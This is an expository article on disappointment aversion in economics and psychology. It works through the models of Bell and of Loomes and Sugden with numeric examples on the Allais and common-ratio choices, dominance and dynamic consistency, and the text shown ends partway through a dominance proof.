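# Disappointment aversion: how prior expectations change the value of outcomes and the taste for risk

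## Gambles, expected utility and the idea of a prior expectation

Disappointment aversion is the tendency to give falling short of an expectation more weight than exceeding it by the same amount. Someone with this tendency will accept a lower average return to avoid outcomes that would disappoint her. Economists and psychologists study it as one of several rival explanations of why people dislike risk. The main formal models are by David Bell (1985), Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (1986), and Faruk Gul (1991).

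An employee who receives a $5,000 bonus will be delighted if she expected nothing and disappointed if she expected $10,000. This example opens *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2011), the online reprint of the paper in which Bell (1985) treated disappointment as a reaction to comparing the outcome of a lottery with one's prior expectations. A prior expectation is what a person expected to get before the outcome was known. A theory that attaches value only to final amounts of money assigns both cases the same value, because the employee's bank balance ends up the same. Bell made the same point with a $10,000 prize, which may please the winner much more as the top prize in a lottery than as the lowest.

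### Expected utility

A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities; many papers say "lottery" or "prospect" instead. A coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails is the gamble ($100, 0.5; $0, 0.5). Its expected value, the average payoff, is $50. To get its expected utility, one replaces each amount x with a number u(x), the utility of that amount to the person, and averages those numbers:

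U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

For example, if u(x) = √x, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so $25 is the certainty equivalent of the toss, the sure amount that this person finds just as good as the gamble.

A risk-averse person would rather receive a gamble's expected value for certain than take the gamble. The person with square-root utility is risk-averse, since a sure $50 gives her a utility of about 7.07 and the toss only 5. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018) state in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, a survey of the field, that an expected-utility maximizer is risk-averse towards every gamble if and only if u is concave, which means that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. If u is a straight line, she is indifferent between the toss and the sure $50. If u bends upward, as x² does, she prefers the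 toss. Her attitude to risk depends entirely on the curve of u, and the formula doesn't include what she was hoping for.

Economists usually apply u to a person's total wealth, which implies almost no risk aversion when the stakes are small. Someone with $10,000 and square-root utility dislikes a 50–50 bet to win or lose $100 about as much as a sure loss of 25 cents. Raising the stake tenfold to $1,000 raises the equivalent loss about a hundredfold, to $25. O'Donoghue and Sprenger report Matthew Rabin's 2000 proof that an expected-utility maximizer who turns down a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down a 50–50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum at all. Refusing the first bet seems ordinary, but it seems absurd to refuse an even chance of gaining millions because of a possible $1,000 loss.

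Dominance requires that a person never prefer one gamble to another if, for every level of outcome, the first gives a lower chance of doing at least that well. For example, it rules out choosing a 50% chance of $100 over a 60% chance of $100. Expected utility satisfies dominance automatically, because moving ten percentage points of probability from $0 to $100 adds 0.1 × (u(100) − u(0)) to the total. A theory of disappointment may not satisfy it without further restrictions, because a better chance of a prize also raises the expectation of winning, which makes losing more disappointing.

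The independence axiom gives expected utility its simple averaging form. It requires that a person who prefers one gamble to another keep that preference when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third gamble. The person with square-root utility prefers a sure $30 to the coin toss for $100, because their expected utilities are 5.48 and 5. Suppose a second coin now decides whether she gets to play, and she gets nothing if it lands tails. Her choice becomes a 50% chance of $30 or a 25% chance of $100, with expected utilities of 2.74 and 2.5, so she still prefers the $30 option. The usual defence of the axiom is that tails on the second coin leaves her with nothing whichever option she picked, so it gives her no reason to change her mind. This assumes that "nothing" is the same outcome in every gamble. If getting nothing feels worse after a good chance of $100 than after a poor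 one, mixing the gambles changes the outcomes as well as their probabilities.

### The common-ratio choices

The French economist Maurice Allais attacked the independence axiom in 1953. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, recount one of his examples. A person can prefer 100 million francs for certain to a 98% chance of 500 million, and yet prefer a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who devised prospect theory, put a more modest version to people in 1979 as a pair of hypothetical choices. Their amounts were in Israeli pounds, which later authors usually turn into dollars. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, give the results:

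| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | $3,000 for sure: 80% chose it | 80% chance of $4,000: 20% chose it |
| Probabilities divided by four | 25% chance of $3,000: 35% chose it | 20% chance of $4,000: 65% chose it |

Set u(0) = 0, which costs nothing because utility has no natural zero. The two majority choices then require:

- $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000: u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000).
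- A 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000: 0.2 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000), and so 0.8 u(4,000) > u(3,000).

No utility function satisfies both lines, however curved it is. With u(x) = xᵃ, for instance, a person takes the safer option in both choices when a is below about 0.78 and the riskier option in both when a is above it. The observed pattern is called the common-ratio effect because the winning probabilities in the second choice are those in the first multiplied by a common ratio, here a quarter. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them must have shown the effect. Blavatskyy and colleagues report that the raw data are lost, so the exact share cannot be recovered.

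Disappointment is a natural explanation for these choices. A person who has an 80% chance of $4,000 and wins nothing gets far less than she expected, while a sure $3,000 cannot disappoint her. When the chances drop to 25% for the $3,000 and 20% for the $4,000, she expects little from either gamble because she will probably win nothing. Losing is then less disappointing, so she may choose the gamble with the larger prize.

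Blavatskyy and colleagues re-examined 143 experimental designs with 14,909 observations. They found the common-ratio effect in 59.4% of the designs, no effect in 30.1% and the reverse pattern in 10.5%. The result depends heavily on the design. In one experiment in their collection, 137 people chose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $40, and then between the same options with the probabilities scaled down. When the experimenters multiplied the probabilities by 0.75, 24 people showed the common-ratio pattern. When they multiplied them by 0.05, 87 people did, but only 41 did when the same gambles were presented in a different format.

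The pattern might also come from mistakes. The person with square-root utility prefers the safer option in both choices, but dividing the probabilities by four also divides the utility gap between the options by four, so she is more likely to pick the wrong option by mistake in the second choice. If she errs 10% of the time in the first choice and 35% in the second, independently, she will show the common-ratio pattern 31.5% of the time and its reverse only 6.5%, even though her preferences fit expected utility. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, therefore asked 900 people for valuations instead of choices. For example, a person might name the certain sum that is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then the sum of which a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under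 expected utility the two answers are the same (with square-root utility, both are $2,560). McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common-ratio preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid soon replied that valuations are themselves biased under reasonable assumptions about noise. They propose a stricter test on choices, which requires that most people take the safer option in the first pair and most take the riskier one in the second. The errors in the example above are too rare to produce this pattern. About 41% of the 143 designs pass, and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' choice data, both figures are 10%, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute largely to the amounts and probabilities chosen. Even a simulated decision maker who follows prospect theory reversed her preference in only 383 of the 3,645 combinations they tried, because in most of the others one option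 was too attractive for her preference to switch.

A majority can still result from a mixture of people who make different kinds of error, so evidence on individuals carries more weight here. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make 198 choices each, with every pair of gambles repeated eleven times, and recorded how long each choice took. People tend to decide faster when the gap in value is larger, so choice frequencies and response times together can sometimes show which option a person prefers under any pattern of noise in a very wide class. The method identified the preferred option in almost 90% of cases, and common-ratio reversals were frequent among them.

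So the effect looks real but patchy. Judging a theory of disappointment on these two choices alone would be a mistake, especially since McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, report regularities across a wider range of amounts and probabilities that no prominent alternative to expected utility explains. The pair remains useful as a common exercise because working any model through it shows exactly where the model departs from expected utility.

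### Disappointment, regret and loss aversion

Disappointment is easy to confuse with regret and loss aversion. Laciana and Weber (2008), in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, distinguish regret from disappointment by what a person compares her outcome with. In regret, she compares it with what another choice would have brought given the same events, while in disappointment she compares it with what her own choice would have brought had events turned out differently. Some models of disappointment replace those other outcomes with a single expected level.

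Loss aversion, a central part of prospect theory, is a stronger response to losses than to equal gains, with both measured from a reference point. Kahneman and Tversky usually took that point to be the person's present wealth, or status quo, but allowed that it could be an expectation instead. In a simple version that O'Donoghue and Sprenger describe, a gain of x counts as x and a loss of x counts as λx, with λ greater than 1. If λ is 2, a 50–50 bet to win or lose $100 scores 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, and the same bet for $1 scores −0.50. The dislike shrinks only in proportion to the stake, which economists call first-order risk aversion, whereas under square-root utility it shrinks faster than the stake.

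One example distinguishes all three. A wheel stops on red or black with equal probability, and a woman may take one of two free tickets. The steady ticket pays $20 on red and $120 on black; the bold ticket pays $0 on red and $130 on black. She takes the steady ticket and expects its average, $70. In a second version, she must take one of the tickets, and every amount is $130 lower. The steady ticket now costs her $110 on red and $10 on black, and she expects to lose $60.

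| Version and colour | Her outcome | Compared with the status quo | Compared with what she expected | Compared with the bold ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free ticket, red | $20 | $20 better | $50 worse | $20 better |
| Free ticket, black | $120 | $120 better | $50 better | $10 worse |
| Bill, red | −$110 | $110 worse | $50 worse | $20 better |
| Bill, black | −$10 | $10 worse | $50 better | $10 worse |

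If the free ticket comes up red, she has reason to be disappointed but not to regret her choice, and she has lost nothing. If it comes up black, she is elated (the term for the good feeling when an outcome exceeds expectation), though she may regret passing over the bold ticket. Subtracting $130 from every amount turns her gains into losses but doesn't change how her outcome compares with what she expected or with what the other ticket would have paid. *Decision affect theory* (1997) describes regret as a reaction to learning that a different choice would have produced something better, so if she never finds out what the bold ticket paid, she has less to regret but can still be disappointed. The employee made no choice about her bonus, so she has no decision to regret.

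Loss aversion around the status quo can't explain the common-ratio choices, because no outcome leaves anyone poorer. Prospect theory instead explains the pattern by assuming that people distort the probabilities. Regret and disappointment are harder to distinguish in these choices. Someone who gambles on the 80% chance and loses may feel disappointed at missing a likely $4,000 and regret giving up a certain $3,000, so dread of either feeling could lead people to choose the certain amount.

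Before working on disappointment, Bell explored in his 1982 paper, *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, the possibility that expected utility appears to fail only because outcomes are described solely in terms of money. Disappointment can be handled the same way, by describing an outcome as "$0 after a good chance of $4,000" and averaging utilities as before. But the theory must also specify what the person expected and how much the shortfall hurts. Otherwise, one could reconcile any choice with expected utility by inventing a suitable feeling.

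For the 80% chance of $4,000, the expectation could be the average payoff, $3,200, or the certainty equivalent, which is $2,560 for the person with square-root utility. It could also be the whole gamble, with $4,000 and $0 each serving as a standard for the other. These expectations all come from the gamble itself, whereas the employee's hope of $10,000 is an inherited expectation, one that formed before the present choice arose and that the choice cannot change. If she and a colleague who had hoped for nothing are offered the same gamble and have the same utility for money, a theory that derives the expectation from the gamble alone must predict the same choice for both.

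## Bell's model: payoff plus psychological satisfaction

Bell took the prior expectation to be the gamble's average payoff. He proposed that the total utility of an outcome is its economic payoff plus psychological satisfaction, which is positive for elation and negative for disappointment. Both feelings grow in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the expectation. Wang (1989), in *A Study of the Disappointment Model in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, restates the model in detail, using e for the weight of elation per dollar above the expectation and d for the weight of disappointment per dollar below it.

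Suppose e is 0.2 and d is 0.6. The $5,000 bonus is then worth 5,000 + 0.2 × 5,000 = $6,000 to an employee who expected nothing, and 5,000 − 0.6 × 5,000 = $2,000 to one who expected $10,000. The worth of a $10,000 prize likewise depends on the gamble it comes from. In an even chance of $10,000 or nothing, it exceeds the expected $5,000 by $5,000 and is worth $11,000. In an even chance of $10,000 or $20,000, it falls $5,000 short of the expected $15,000 and is worth $7,000.

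### The two-outcome formula

Bell's basic model isolates the effect of disappointment by leaving out regret, envy and comparisons with the status quo, and by assuming that each extra dollar is worth the same. Someone who felt neither elation nor disappointment would therefore be indifferent between a gamble and getting its average payoff for certain. If a gamble pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise, the person expects the average, px + (1−p)y.

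1. If she gets x, she beats her expectation by (1−p)(x−y), so her elation is worth e(1−p)(x−y).
2. If she gets y, she falls short by p(x−y), so her disappointment costs her dp(x−y).
3. She gets x with probability p and y with probability 1−p. Her average satisfaction is therefore p × e(1−p)(x−y) − (1−p) × dp(x−y), which simplifies to −(d−e)p(1−p)(x−y).
4. Adding this to the average payoff, and writing k for d−e, gives:

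Value = px + (1−p)y − k·p(1−p)(x−y)

A sure amount involves no surprise, so it is worth its face value. The formula therefore gives the gamble's certainty equivalent in dollars. For an even chance of $10,000 or nothing with k = 0.4, the average payoff is $5,000 and the deduction is 0.4 × 0.25 × 10,000 = $1,000, so the certainty equivalent is $4,000.

A weight of 0.6 on disappointment and 0.2 on elation produces this value, because winning is then worth $11,000 and losing −$3,000. Weights of 0.4 and 0 also produce it, since winning is worth $10,000 and losing −$2,000. Choices depend only on the difference between the weights, k, so someone who feels both emotions strongly can make the same choices as someone who feels only mild disappointment. If the weights are equal, k is zero and the feelings cancel out on average, however intense they are. If elation weighs more, k is negative and the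 person values gambles above their average payoff. Laciana and Weber describe a positive k as the assumed normal case, and cite 1997 work by Inman, Dyer and Jia in which disappointment had much stronger effects than elation.

### Risk aversion with a straight-line value of money

A person with a positive k is risk-averse even though her second $5,000 is worth as much to her as her first. An economist who assumed expected utility would wrongly infer from her choices that her utility function is concave. With k = 0.4, she finds $4,000 as good as a 50% chance of $10,000, so he would assign $4,000 half the utility of $10,000. She also finds $1,600 as good as a 50% chance of $4,000, so he would assign $1,600 a quarter of the utility of $10,000. He would then predict that she values a 25% chance of $10,000 at $1,600. But the deduction for that gamble is 0.4 × 0.1875 × 10,000 = $750, so she values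 it at $1,750, and no single utility curve fits all three valuations.

The deduction is also proportional to the stake, so Bell's model produces first-order risk aversion and avoids the absurd conclusion in Rabin's proof about small bets. A 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 has an average payoff of $5, and the deduction is k × 0.25 × 210, or $5.25 if k is 0.1. Someone with that modest k turns the bet down at every level of wealth, but accepts a 50–50 bet to lose $1,000 once the possible gain exceeds about $1,105.

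### The common-ratio choices

With k = 0.5, Bell's formula reproduces both majority choices, the sure $3,000 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second:

| Option | Average payoff | Deduction | Value if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | $3,000 | 0 | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,200 | 640k | $2,880 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $750 | 562.5k | $469 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $800 | 640k | $480 |

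A person chooses the sure $3,000 in the first comparison if 3,000 > 3,200 − 640k, that is, if k is above 0.3125. They choose the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second if 800 − 640k > 750 − 562.5k, that is, if k is below about 0.645. A person whose k is between these two values therefore makes both choices. Someone with a lower k takes the riskier option both times, and someone with a higher k takes the safer option both times.

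The deductions in the table suggest that people take the $4,000 gamble in the second pair because the alternative can now disappoint them too. The sure $3,000 cannot disappoint anyone, but a 25% chance of $3,000 brings almost as much disappointment as the gamble on $4,000. Losing the $4,000 gamble does hurt less at long odds, since the shortfall drops from $3,200 to $800, but losing is also four times as likely, so the gamble's average disappointment doesn't change.

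This reversal doesn't depend on the particular amounts. Wang proves that a person who is indifferent between a chance q of x and a higher chance p of a smaller prize y will prefer the gamble on x once both chances are multiplied by the same fraction r. The gamble on x is then worth r(1−r)(1−k)(qx−py) more than the gamble on y. This difference is positive if k lies between 0 and 1, because she would have been indifferent at the start only if the riskier gamble had the higher average payoff (qx > py).

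If the averages are equal, though, the effect disappears. A 75% chance of $4,000 has the same average as a sure $3,000, and anyone with a positive k prefers the sure $3,000. They still prefer the safer option when both probabilities are divided by four, because the deduction is then about 609k for the chance of $4,000 and 563k for the chance of $3,000. Laciana and Weber credit this objection to Loomes and Sugden, who showed that disappointment strictly proportional to the shortfall cannot produce the reversal between options with equal averages.

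### Paying to avoid disappointment

In *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Bell considered someone who swaps a 50–50 gamble on $2,000 or nothing for a sure $950. He suggested that she may be giving up $50 on average to remove the possibility of disappointment. The usual explanation is instead that her second $1,000 is worth less to her than her first. In his model, the gamble is worth 1,000 − 500k to her, so she swaps if k is above 0.1. He added that someone who finds the thrill of winning worth the risk of losing may keep the gamble.

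Such a premium is difficult to measure in practice, because someone who keeps the ticket and wins nothing may also regret having refused $950. Bell's *Reply—Putting a Premium on Regret* (1985) responded to a critic, Anand, who was concerned about the converse problem, that an attempt to measure what people would sacrifice to avoid regret might also measure disappointment.

Bell also thought that people may be sensitive to how a lottery is resolved. Wang connects this idea with a third problem that Kahneman and Tversky put to 141 people. In the first stage, a player has a 75% chance of going home with nothing. If she gets through, she chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. Her overall chances are 25% for the $3,000 and 20% for the $4,000, the same as in the second common-ratio choice, which has only one stage. Yet 78% chose the $3,000 in the two-stage game, whereas 65%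 had chosen the $4,000 gamble in the single-stage version. Wang suggests that a player who gets through the first stage raises her expectations sharply and becomes afraid of losing what she now seems to have.

One can extend Bell's formula to this game by adding the assumption that the player updates her expectation between the stages and feels each change separately. If she plans to gamble on the $4,000, she begins with an expectation of $800. The first stage either raises it to $3,200 or reduces it to nothing, which lowers her psychological satisfaction by 600k on average. If she reaches the second stage, it lowers her satisfaction by another 640k on average, or 160k when seen from the start. The plan is therefore worth 800 − 760k, or $420 with k = 0.5. The plan to take the $3,000 is still worth $469, since its second stage brings no news. With this assumption, the same k fits the majority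 choice in all three problems.

### Why k cannot exceed 1

Suppose k is 1.5 and someone offers the person a free 10% chance of $100. The average payoff is $10 and the deduction is 1.5 × 0.09 × 100 = $13.50, so the ticket is worth −$3.50 to her. She would pay to get rid of it, even though it cannot lose her money. This violates dominance, because for every positive amount up to $100, she is more likely to receive at least that much with the ticket than without it.

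When y is zero, the value of the gamble is px(1 − k + kp). The problem begins when k is greater than 1, because the value is then negative for every winning probability below 1 − 1/k, which is one in three when k is 1.5. The slight chance of winning raises her expectation, and her dread of disappointment outweighs the prize. If k is 1 or less, the value is never negative, and a better chance or a larger prize always makes the gamble more attractive.

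Cillo and Delquié (2013), in *Mean-Risk Analysis with Enhanced Behavioral Content*, prove a more general version of the limit. In their model, the deduction for a two-outcome gamble is p(1−p)H(x−y), where H can be a curve instead of a fixed multiple of the gap. The model satisfies dominance if and only if the slope of H is always between 0 and 1. Their explanation is that a person's sensitivity to differences between outcomes should not exceed her sensitivity to the outcomes themselves.

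The limit allows the common-ratio pattern, which needs a k of at most 0.645, but it restricts how much risk aversion disappointment can explain. Even at k = 1, a person values a 50–50 chance of $10,000 at $2,500 and accepts a 50–50 bet to lose $1,000 if the possible gain exceeds $3,000. Anyone who rejects better terms than these must have another reason for caution, such as valuing each extra dollar less than the one before.

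### The unexplained expectation

Bell's formula takes the expectation as given and doesn't explain how people form it. Wang points out that an optimist may expect more from a gamble than a pessimist does. A higher expectation lowers the gamble's value. With e = 0.2 and d = 0.6, a fair chance of $10,000 is worth $4,000 to someone who expects the average of $5,000. If she expects $6,000, winning is worth $10,800 and losing −$3,600, so the gamble is worth $3,600. If she expects $4,000, it is worth $4,400, which gives her a reason to cultivate pessimism.

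The formula also has no term for what someone expected before being offered the gamble. It uses the gamble's average payoff as their expectation instead.

Even if people expect the average, the gap between outcome and expectation may not determine how they feel. Wang compares four gambles that each pay about $1,000 on average: a 10% chance of $10,000, a 50% chance of $2,000, a 90% chance of $1,111 and a 99.9% chance of $1,001. In Bell's basic model, losing any of them is equally disappointing, because the shortfall is always about $1,000. Wang argues that losing the last one would hurt most, since the person had been almost certain to win. Elation raises the same problem. Suppose one gamble offers a 90% chance of $10,000, and another offers a 0.1% chance of $10,000 and otherwise pays $8,999. Both pay about $9,000 on average, so winning $10,000 is equally elating in the model, but the unlikely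 win should be more thrilling. These are thought experiments, and Wang has no data on how people would feel.

A more flexible version, which Wang credits to Bell and traces back to prospect theory, lets the feelings depend directly on the probabilities. Let w(p) be the elation from winning a $1 prize that had a probability p, and l(p) the disappointment from missing it. Then:

Value = y + (x−y)·π(p), where π(p) = p + p·w(p) − (1−p)·l(p)

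The basic model is the special case in which w(p) = e(1−p) and l(p) = dp. In general, the person chooses as if they had replaced the true probability p with a distorted one, π(p). This makes the psychology hard to test with choices alone, because someone who dreads disappointment and someone who misjudges probabilities can put the same value on every two-outcome gamble. Asking people for certainty equivalents is enough to find π and predict their choices, but separating elation from disappointment also requires asking them to compare outcomes together with the feelings that accompany them.

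### Gambles with more than two outcomes

With three or more outcomes, the formula can be extended in several ways, which can give different values. The most direct way is to keep the average payoff as the expectation and deduct k times the average shortfall below it, counting outcomes above the expectation as zero. Cillo and Delquié compare each outcome with every other possible outcome. If the psychological effect is proportional to the gaps, their deduction is k times the sum of pᵢpⱼ(xᵢ−xⱼ) over all pairs, where xᵢ is the larger outcome in each pair. With two outcomes, both methods deduct k·p(1−p)(x−y).

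Consider a gamble with equal chances of $0, $4,500 and $9,000. The average is $4,500. Only the $0 outcome is below average, by $4,500, and it has a one-in-three chance, so the direct method deducts 1,500k. The pairwise method deducts one-ninth of the sum of the gaps between outcomes ($4,500, $4,500 and $9,000), or 2,000k. An even chance of $1,000 or $8,000 has the same average, and both methods deduct 1,750k from it. A person with k = 0.5 therefore values the even chance at $3,625. She values the three-outcome gamble at $3,750 under the direct method, so she prefers it, but at $3,500 under the pairwise method, so she prefers the even chance. We can't use Bell's formula to choose between the methods, because it covers only two-outcome gambles, where they agree.

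Jianmin Jia, James Dyer and John Butler generalised Bell's approach in 2001. According to Chauveau and Nalpas (2010), in *Disappointment Models*, they advocated the gamble's expected value as the point of comparison, which is the direct method's choice. For a person to whom every dollar is worth the same, a general formula of this kind is:

Value = average payoff + average of R(outcome − average payoff)

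Here R is the psychological reaction to a gap, with R(0) = 0. In Bell's basic model, R is made up of two straight lines that meet at zero, with slope e for elation and d for disappointment. Jia, Dyer and Butler gave explicit formulas that allow other shapes. If disappointment grows with the square of the shortfall, for example, missing an expectation by $2,000 hurts four times as much as missing it by $1,000. A curved reaction also removes the proportionality that prevents Bell's basic model from producing the common-ratio effect between options with equal averages.

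Their work belongs to an approach that treats choice as a trade-off between a gamble's value, usually its average payoff, and its risk. The encyclopedia article *Axiomatic Measures of Risk and Risk-Value Models* lists generalized disappointment models as one of three useful classes of risk-value model, and bases the framework on the axioms of two-attribute expected utility. Chauveau and Nalpas nevertheless complain that the 2001 models lack an axiomatic basis. They want conditions that an experimenter could test by observing choices between gambles, without first assuming that people weigh an average against a separate measure of risk.

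## Loomes and Sugden: disappointment measured in utility

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden formalised disappointment at about the same time as Bell and, as Chauveau and Nalpas note, independently of him. In the theory of Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, each outcome has a basic utility u(x), which disappointment reduces and elation increases. The prior expectation is the gamble's expected utility, U. An outcome x is then worth u(x) + D(u(x) − U), where D turns the gap between the outcome and the expectation into a feeling. Averaging over the outcomes gives:

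Value = U + average of D(u(x) − U)

If D is always zero, this is ordinary expected utility.

Measuring the gap in utility can change which outcomes count as disappointing. Take equal chances of $0, $3,600 and $10,000, and a person with square-root utility. The three utilities are 0, 60 and 100, so her expected utility is 53.3, the utility of about $2,844. Winning $3,600 therefore pleases her, although it is $933 below the average payoff and would disappoint someone in Bell's model. *A second-generation disappointment aversion theory of decision making under risk*, which presents a later theory that adds two parameters to expected utility, puts the boundary between disappointment and elation in the same place.

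### The curve of D

Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007), in *Eliciting Gul’s Theory of Disappointment Aversion by the Tradeoff Method*, list the assumptions about D:

- D(0) = 0, and D never falls as the gap rises.
- D(−z) = −D(z), so a shortfall hurts exactly as much as an equal surplus pleases.
- D is convex above zero and concave below it, so large gaps count more than proportionally.

The second assumption sets Bell's k, the extra weight on disappointment, to zero. If D were a straight line, disappointment and elation would cancel out on average and leave expected utility, so any departure from expected utility has to come from the curvature of D.

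A simple curve with these properties is D(z) = c·z·|z|. Let u(x) = x, so that utility is in dollars, and let c = 0.00015. Missing an expectation by $1,000 then costs $150, and missing it by $2,000 costs $600. Someone with an 80% chance of $4,000 expects $3,200. If she wins, she is $800 above her expectation and gains another 0.00015 × 800² = $96. If she loses, she is $3,200 below it and suffers $1,536 of disappointment. On average her feelings cost her 0.2 × 1,536 − 0.8 × 96 = $230, so the gamble is worth $2,970. The same steps give the other values:

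| Option | Expectation | Feeling if she wins | Feeling if she loses | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | $3,000 | 0 | – | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,200 | +$96 | −$1,536 | $2,970 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $750 | +$759 | −$84 | $877 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $800 | +$1,536 | −$96 | $1,030 |

She takes the sure $3,000 in the first pair and the chance of $4,000 in the second, which is the common-ratio pattern. With this D, any c above about 0.00013 produces this pattern.

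The average surplus above an expectation always equals the average shortfall below it. In the 80% gamble both are $640: a surplus of $800 four times in five, and a shortfall of $3,200 once in five. A curved D gives more weight per dollar to the larger gap, which is also the rarer one. When winning is likely, the large gap is a disappointment, and when winning is unlikely, it is an elation. For a chance p of winning x, the gain-loss term works out as:

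c·x²·p(1−p)(1−2p)

This is negative when p is above one half and positive when p is below it. Both long shots in the second pair are therefore worth more than their average payoffs, and people gamble because the thrill of an unlikely $4,000 is greater than the thrill of the smaller prize. The reason is different in Bell's model, where both long shots are worth less than their average payoffs.

With this curve, unlike with proportional disappointment, the preference can also reverse between options with equal averages. A 75% chance of $4,000 averages $3,000 but is worth only $2,775, so a sure $3,000 is preferred. When both chances are divided by four, the gamble on $4,000 is worth $979 and the gamble on $3,000 is worth $877, so the preference reverses, as it does for any positive c.

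Symmetry also has a drawback. In a 50–50 gamble the two gaps are equal and the feelings cancel, so someone with a straight-line u accepts every 50–50 bet with a positive average. She takes the bet to lose $100 or gain $110, which she could refuse under Bell's model. Her dislike of other gambles fades quickly as the stakes shrink, because the gain-loss term depends on the square of the prize. This D therefore can't by itself explain why people turn down small, favourable bets. However, under this theory the same person can both gamble and insure. With c = 0.00015, she would pay up to $43 for a 1% chance of $3,000, and also up to $43 to insure against a 1% risk of losing $3,000.

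### Choices with a shared outcome

Loomes and Sugden also apply the theory to violations of Savage's sure-thing principle. Leonard Savage, who built the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, required that a preference between two options not depend on what they have in common. Laciana and Weber describe a counterexample from Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options.

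Suppose the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 1.12, and c is 0.4 on this scale. The first gamble has an expected utility of 1.002, slightly better than the sure million. But getting nothing, which has a 1% chance, would be a very large disappointment, and this lowers the gamble's value to 0.9985. In the second pair, expectations are low. The chance of $5 million has a value of 0.148 and the chance of $1 million 0.141, so the person makes the usual choice in both pairs.

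Laciana and Weber fit the same choices with the opposite curve. They compare each outcome with the best one the gamble could have produced, and find that disappointment must grow less than proportionally to the shortfall. In the second pair, both gambles usually end far below their best outcome. People still choose the gamble for $5 million, so missing it cannot hurt very much more than missing $1 million. The curve inferred from choices therefore depends on the expectation assumed.

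### Plans and second thoughts

A common argument against violating independence is that people who do so will not keep to their own plans. Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game can illustrate this argument. It gives players a 25% chance of reaching a choice between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000.

Suppose the person with c = 0.00015 plans by looking only at the overall probabilities. She intends to gamble, because a 20% chance of $4,000 is worth $1,030 to her and a 25% chance of $3,000 only $877. If she gets through the first stage and treats what follows as a fresh choice, the gamble is worth $2,970 to her, so she takes the sure $3,000. She drops her plan even though she had already allowed for everything she learned. A trader could charge her $100 at the start to swap the $3,000 option for the gamble, and $20 after the first stage to swap back.

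Loomes and Sugden maintain that violations of the sure-thing principle can be rational and dynamically consistent, and that so can the isolation effect, the tendency to choose as if the shared first stage were not there. The argument about the trader relies on two assumptions that are hard to reconcile once expectations matter. The first is that when the player plans, her feelings depend only on where the whole game might end. The second is that when she reaches the second stage, she forgets what she expected at the start. Dropping either assumption can restore consistency.

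Suppose she revises her expectation after the first stage and knows in advance that she will. Reaching the second stage is then worth $3,000 to her if she plans to take the money and $2,970 if she plans to gamble. At the start, her 25% chance of getting there is worth $877 under the first plan and $866 under the second, so she plans to take the $3,000 and later does. This matches the majority choice in the two-stage game. It is also consistent with her preference for the $4,000 gamble when a single draw settles everything, because her expectations along the way differ between the two games.

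If the first stage instead leaves her expectation at the original $800, the sure $3,000 exceeds it by $2,200 and is worth $3,726 in all. The gamble is worth $4,410, since losing would put her only $800 below her expectation. She therefore gambles, as planned. The trader can sell her the first swap, which she wants, but not the second.

Her choices in the first case are consistent only if she counts the disappointment she may feel in the second stage when she works out how much getting through the first is worth. If she used only the average payoffs as her expectations at each stage, she would value the plan to gamble at $886 and the alternative at $877, but she would abandon the plan on reaching the second stage.

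According to Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt's summary, Loomes and Sugden argue that consistently maximising expected satisfaction, including anticipated disappointment and elation, is not an irrational goal. They argue that Savage's principle, like independence, is compelling only if winning nothing is the same experience in every gamble. Including the feeling in the description of the outcome does not rescue the standard axioms, because they allow any outcome to be paired with any event, even a certain one, and nobody can receive "nothing, after a near-certain million" for sure.

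### Keeping dominance

The curve can't bend too sharply. With c = 0.00015, the person values a 40% chance of $20,000 at $10,880 and a 60% chance of it at only $9,120. The higher chance makes winning less elating and losing more disappointing, so much so that she would choose the worse gamble, which violates dominance.

According to Chauveau and Nalpas, in *A Theory of Disappointment*, Loomes and Sugden showed that restrictions on the shape of D can preserve dominance and still predict both the common-ratio and isolation effects. A sufficient condition is that the slope of D always lies between 0 and 1:

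1. Suppose an outcome has probability p, and its utility rises by a small amount δ. Basic utility rises by pδ on average.
2. The improved outcome also compares better with any given expectation, which cannot make the person feel worse.
3. But the expectation rises by pδ, so every outcome now compares worse with it by that amount. If the slope of D is never above 1, this costs at most pδ.

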